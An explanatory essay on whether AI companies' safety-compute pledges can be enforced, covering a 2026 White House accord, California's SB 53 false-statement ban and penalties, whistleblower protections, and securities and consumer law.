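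In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

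The accord contains no commitment on safety spending, and Gan notes that it sets aside no compute for safety research. An auditor could find every control working at a company that had stopped all alignment research. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards, and they could use those meetings to define safety compute. SB 53 might then give the definition some force, because the law requires a company's framework to describe how it incorporates industry standards. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

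### Could a false claim break the law?

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The ban could well cover a false claim about spending on defences against biological weapons. It is less certain to cover a false claim about spending on "safety" in general, particularly if the company's definition includes politeness and privacy. A company that defines safety broadly might therefore be able to report more safety spending and also have a better legal defence if the claim is false.

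The ban doesn't cover statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Lawmakers added this exception while revising the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It would protect an honest mistake in sorting jobs, and probably also a generous published definition. The revisions also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. A company that withheld 10 million GPU-hours from its safety team and sold them at $2 each would take in $20 million, 20 times the maximum penalty.

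The same revisions removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, though employees keep theirs. A contractor who sorts jobs or keeps the cluster's records might see that a safety team was short of compute, as Superalignment's members did, but would have less protection than an employee for reporting it.

Securities law is broader in one respect, because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus whether or not it concerns a catastrophe. They would have to show that the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have cared about it. That might be hard if a company claimed $360 million of safety compute but used only $180 million, since the difference would be 2 percent of a half-year bill like Anthropic's, and some investors would prefer that the rest went to products. The case would be stronger after an accident, when shareholders could argue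 that the false figure had hidden a danger and that they lost money when the truth came out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post points out that listed companies must report a serious cyberattack within four business days. They have no comparable duty to report a cut in safety spending.

Consumer law might apply if a company used its safety spending figure to sell its products. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead customers about something that affects their choice. For example, a business might choose a chatbot because an advertisement falsely promised that a fifth of the maker's compute went to safety. Claims made in a research post or a letter to senators would be harder to link to a sale.

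All of these routes depend on showing that the statement was false, which is hard when a pledge is vague. For example, a lawyer could defend several readings of OpenAI's 20 percent promise. A company also hasn't lied if it sincerely meant to keep a promise and later abandoned it. A court might order damages or a fine, but it would be unlikely to order the company to give its safety team the promised chips.

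Liability for false statements can also discourage useful ones. A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, worries that companies will find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception should reduce that fear, though a cautious lawyer may still advise a company not to publish an exact share when the law doesn't require it. If the law required every large developer to report its exclusive and inclusive shares under a common definition, staying silent would no longer be the safest choice, and checkers would have a specific claim to test.
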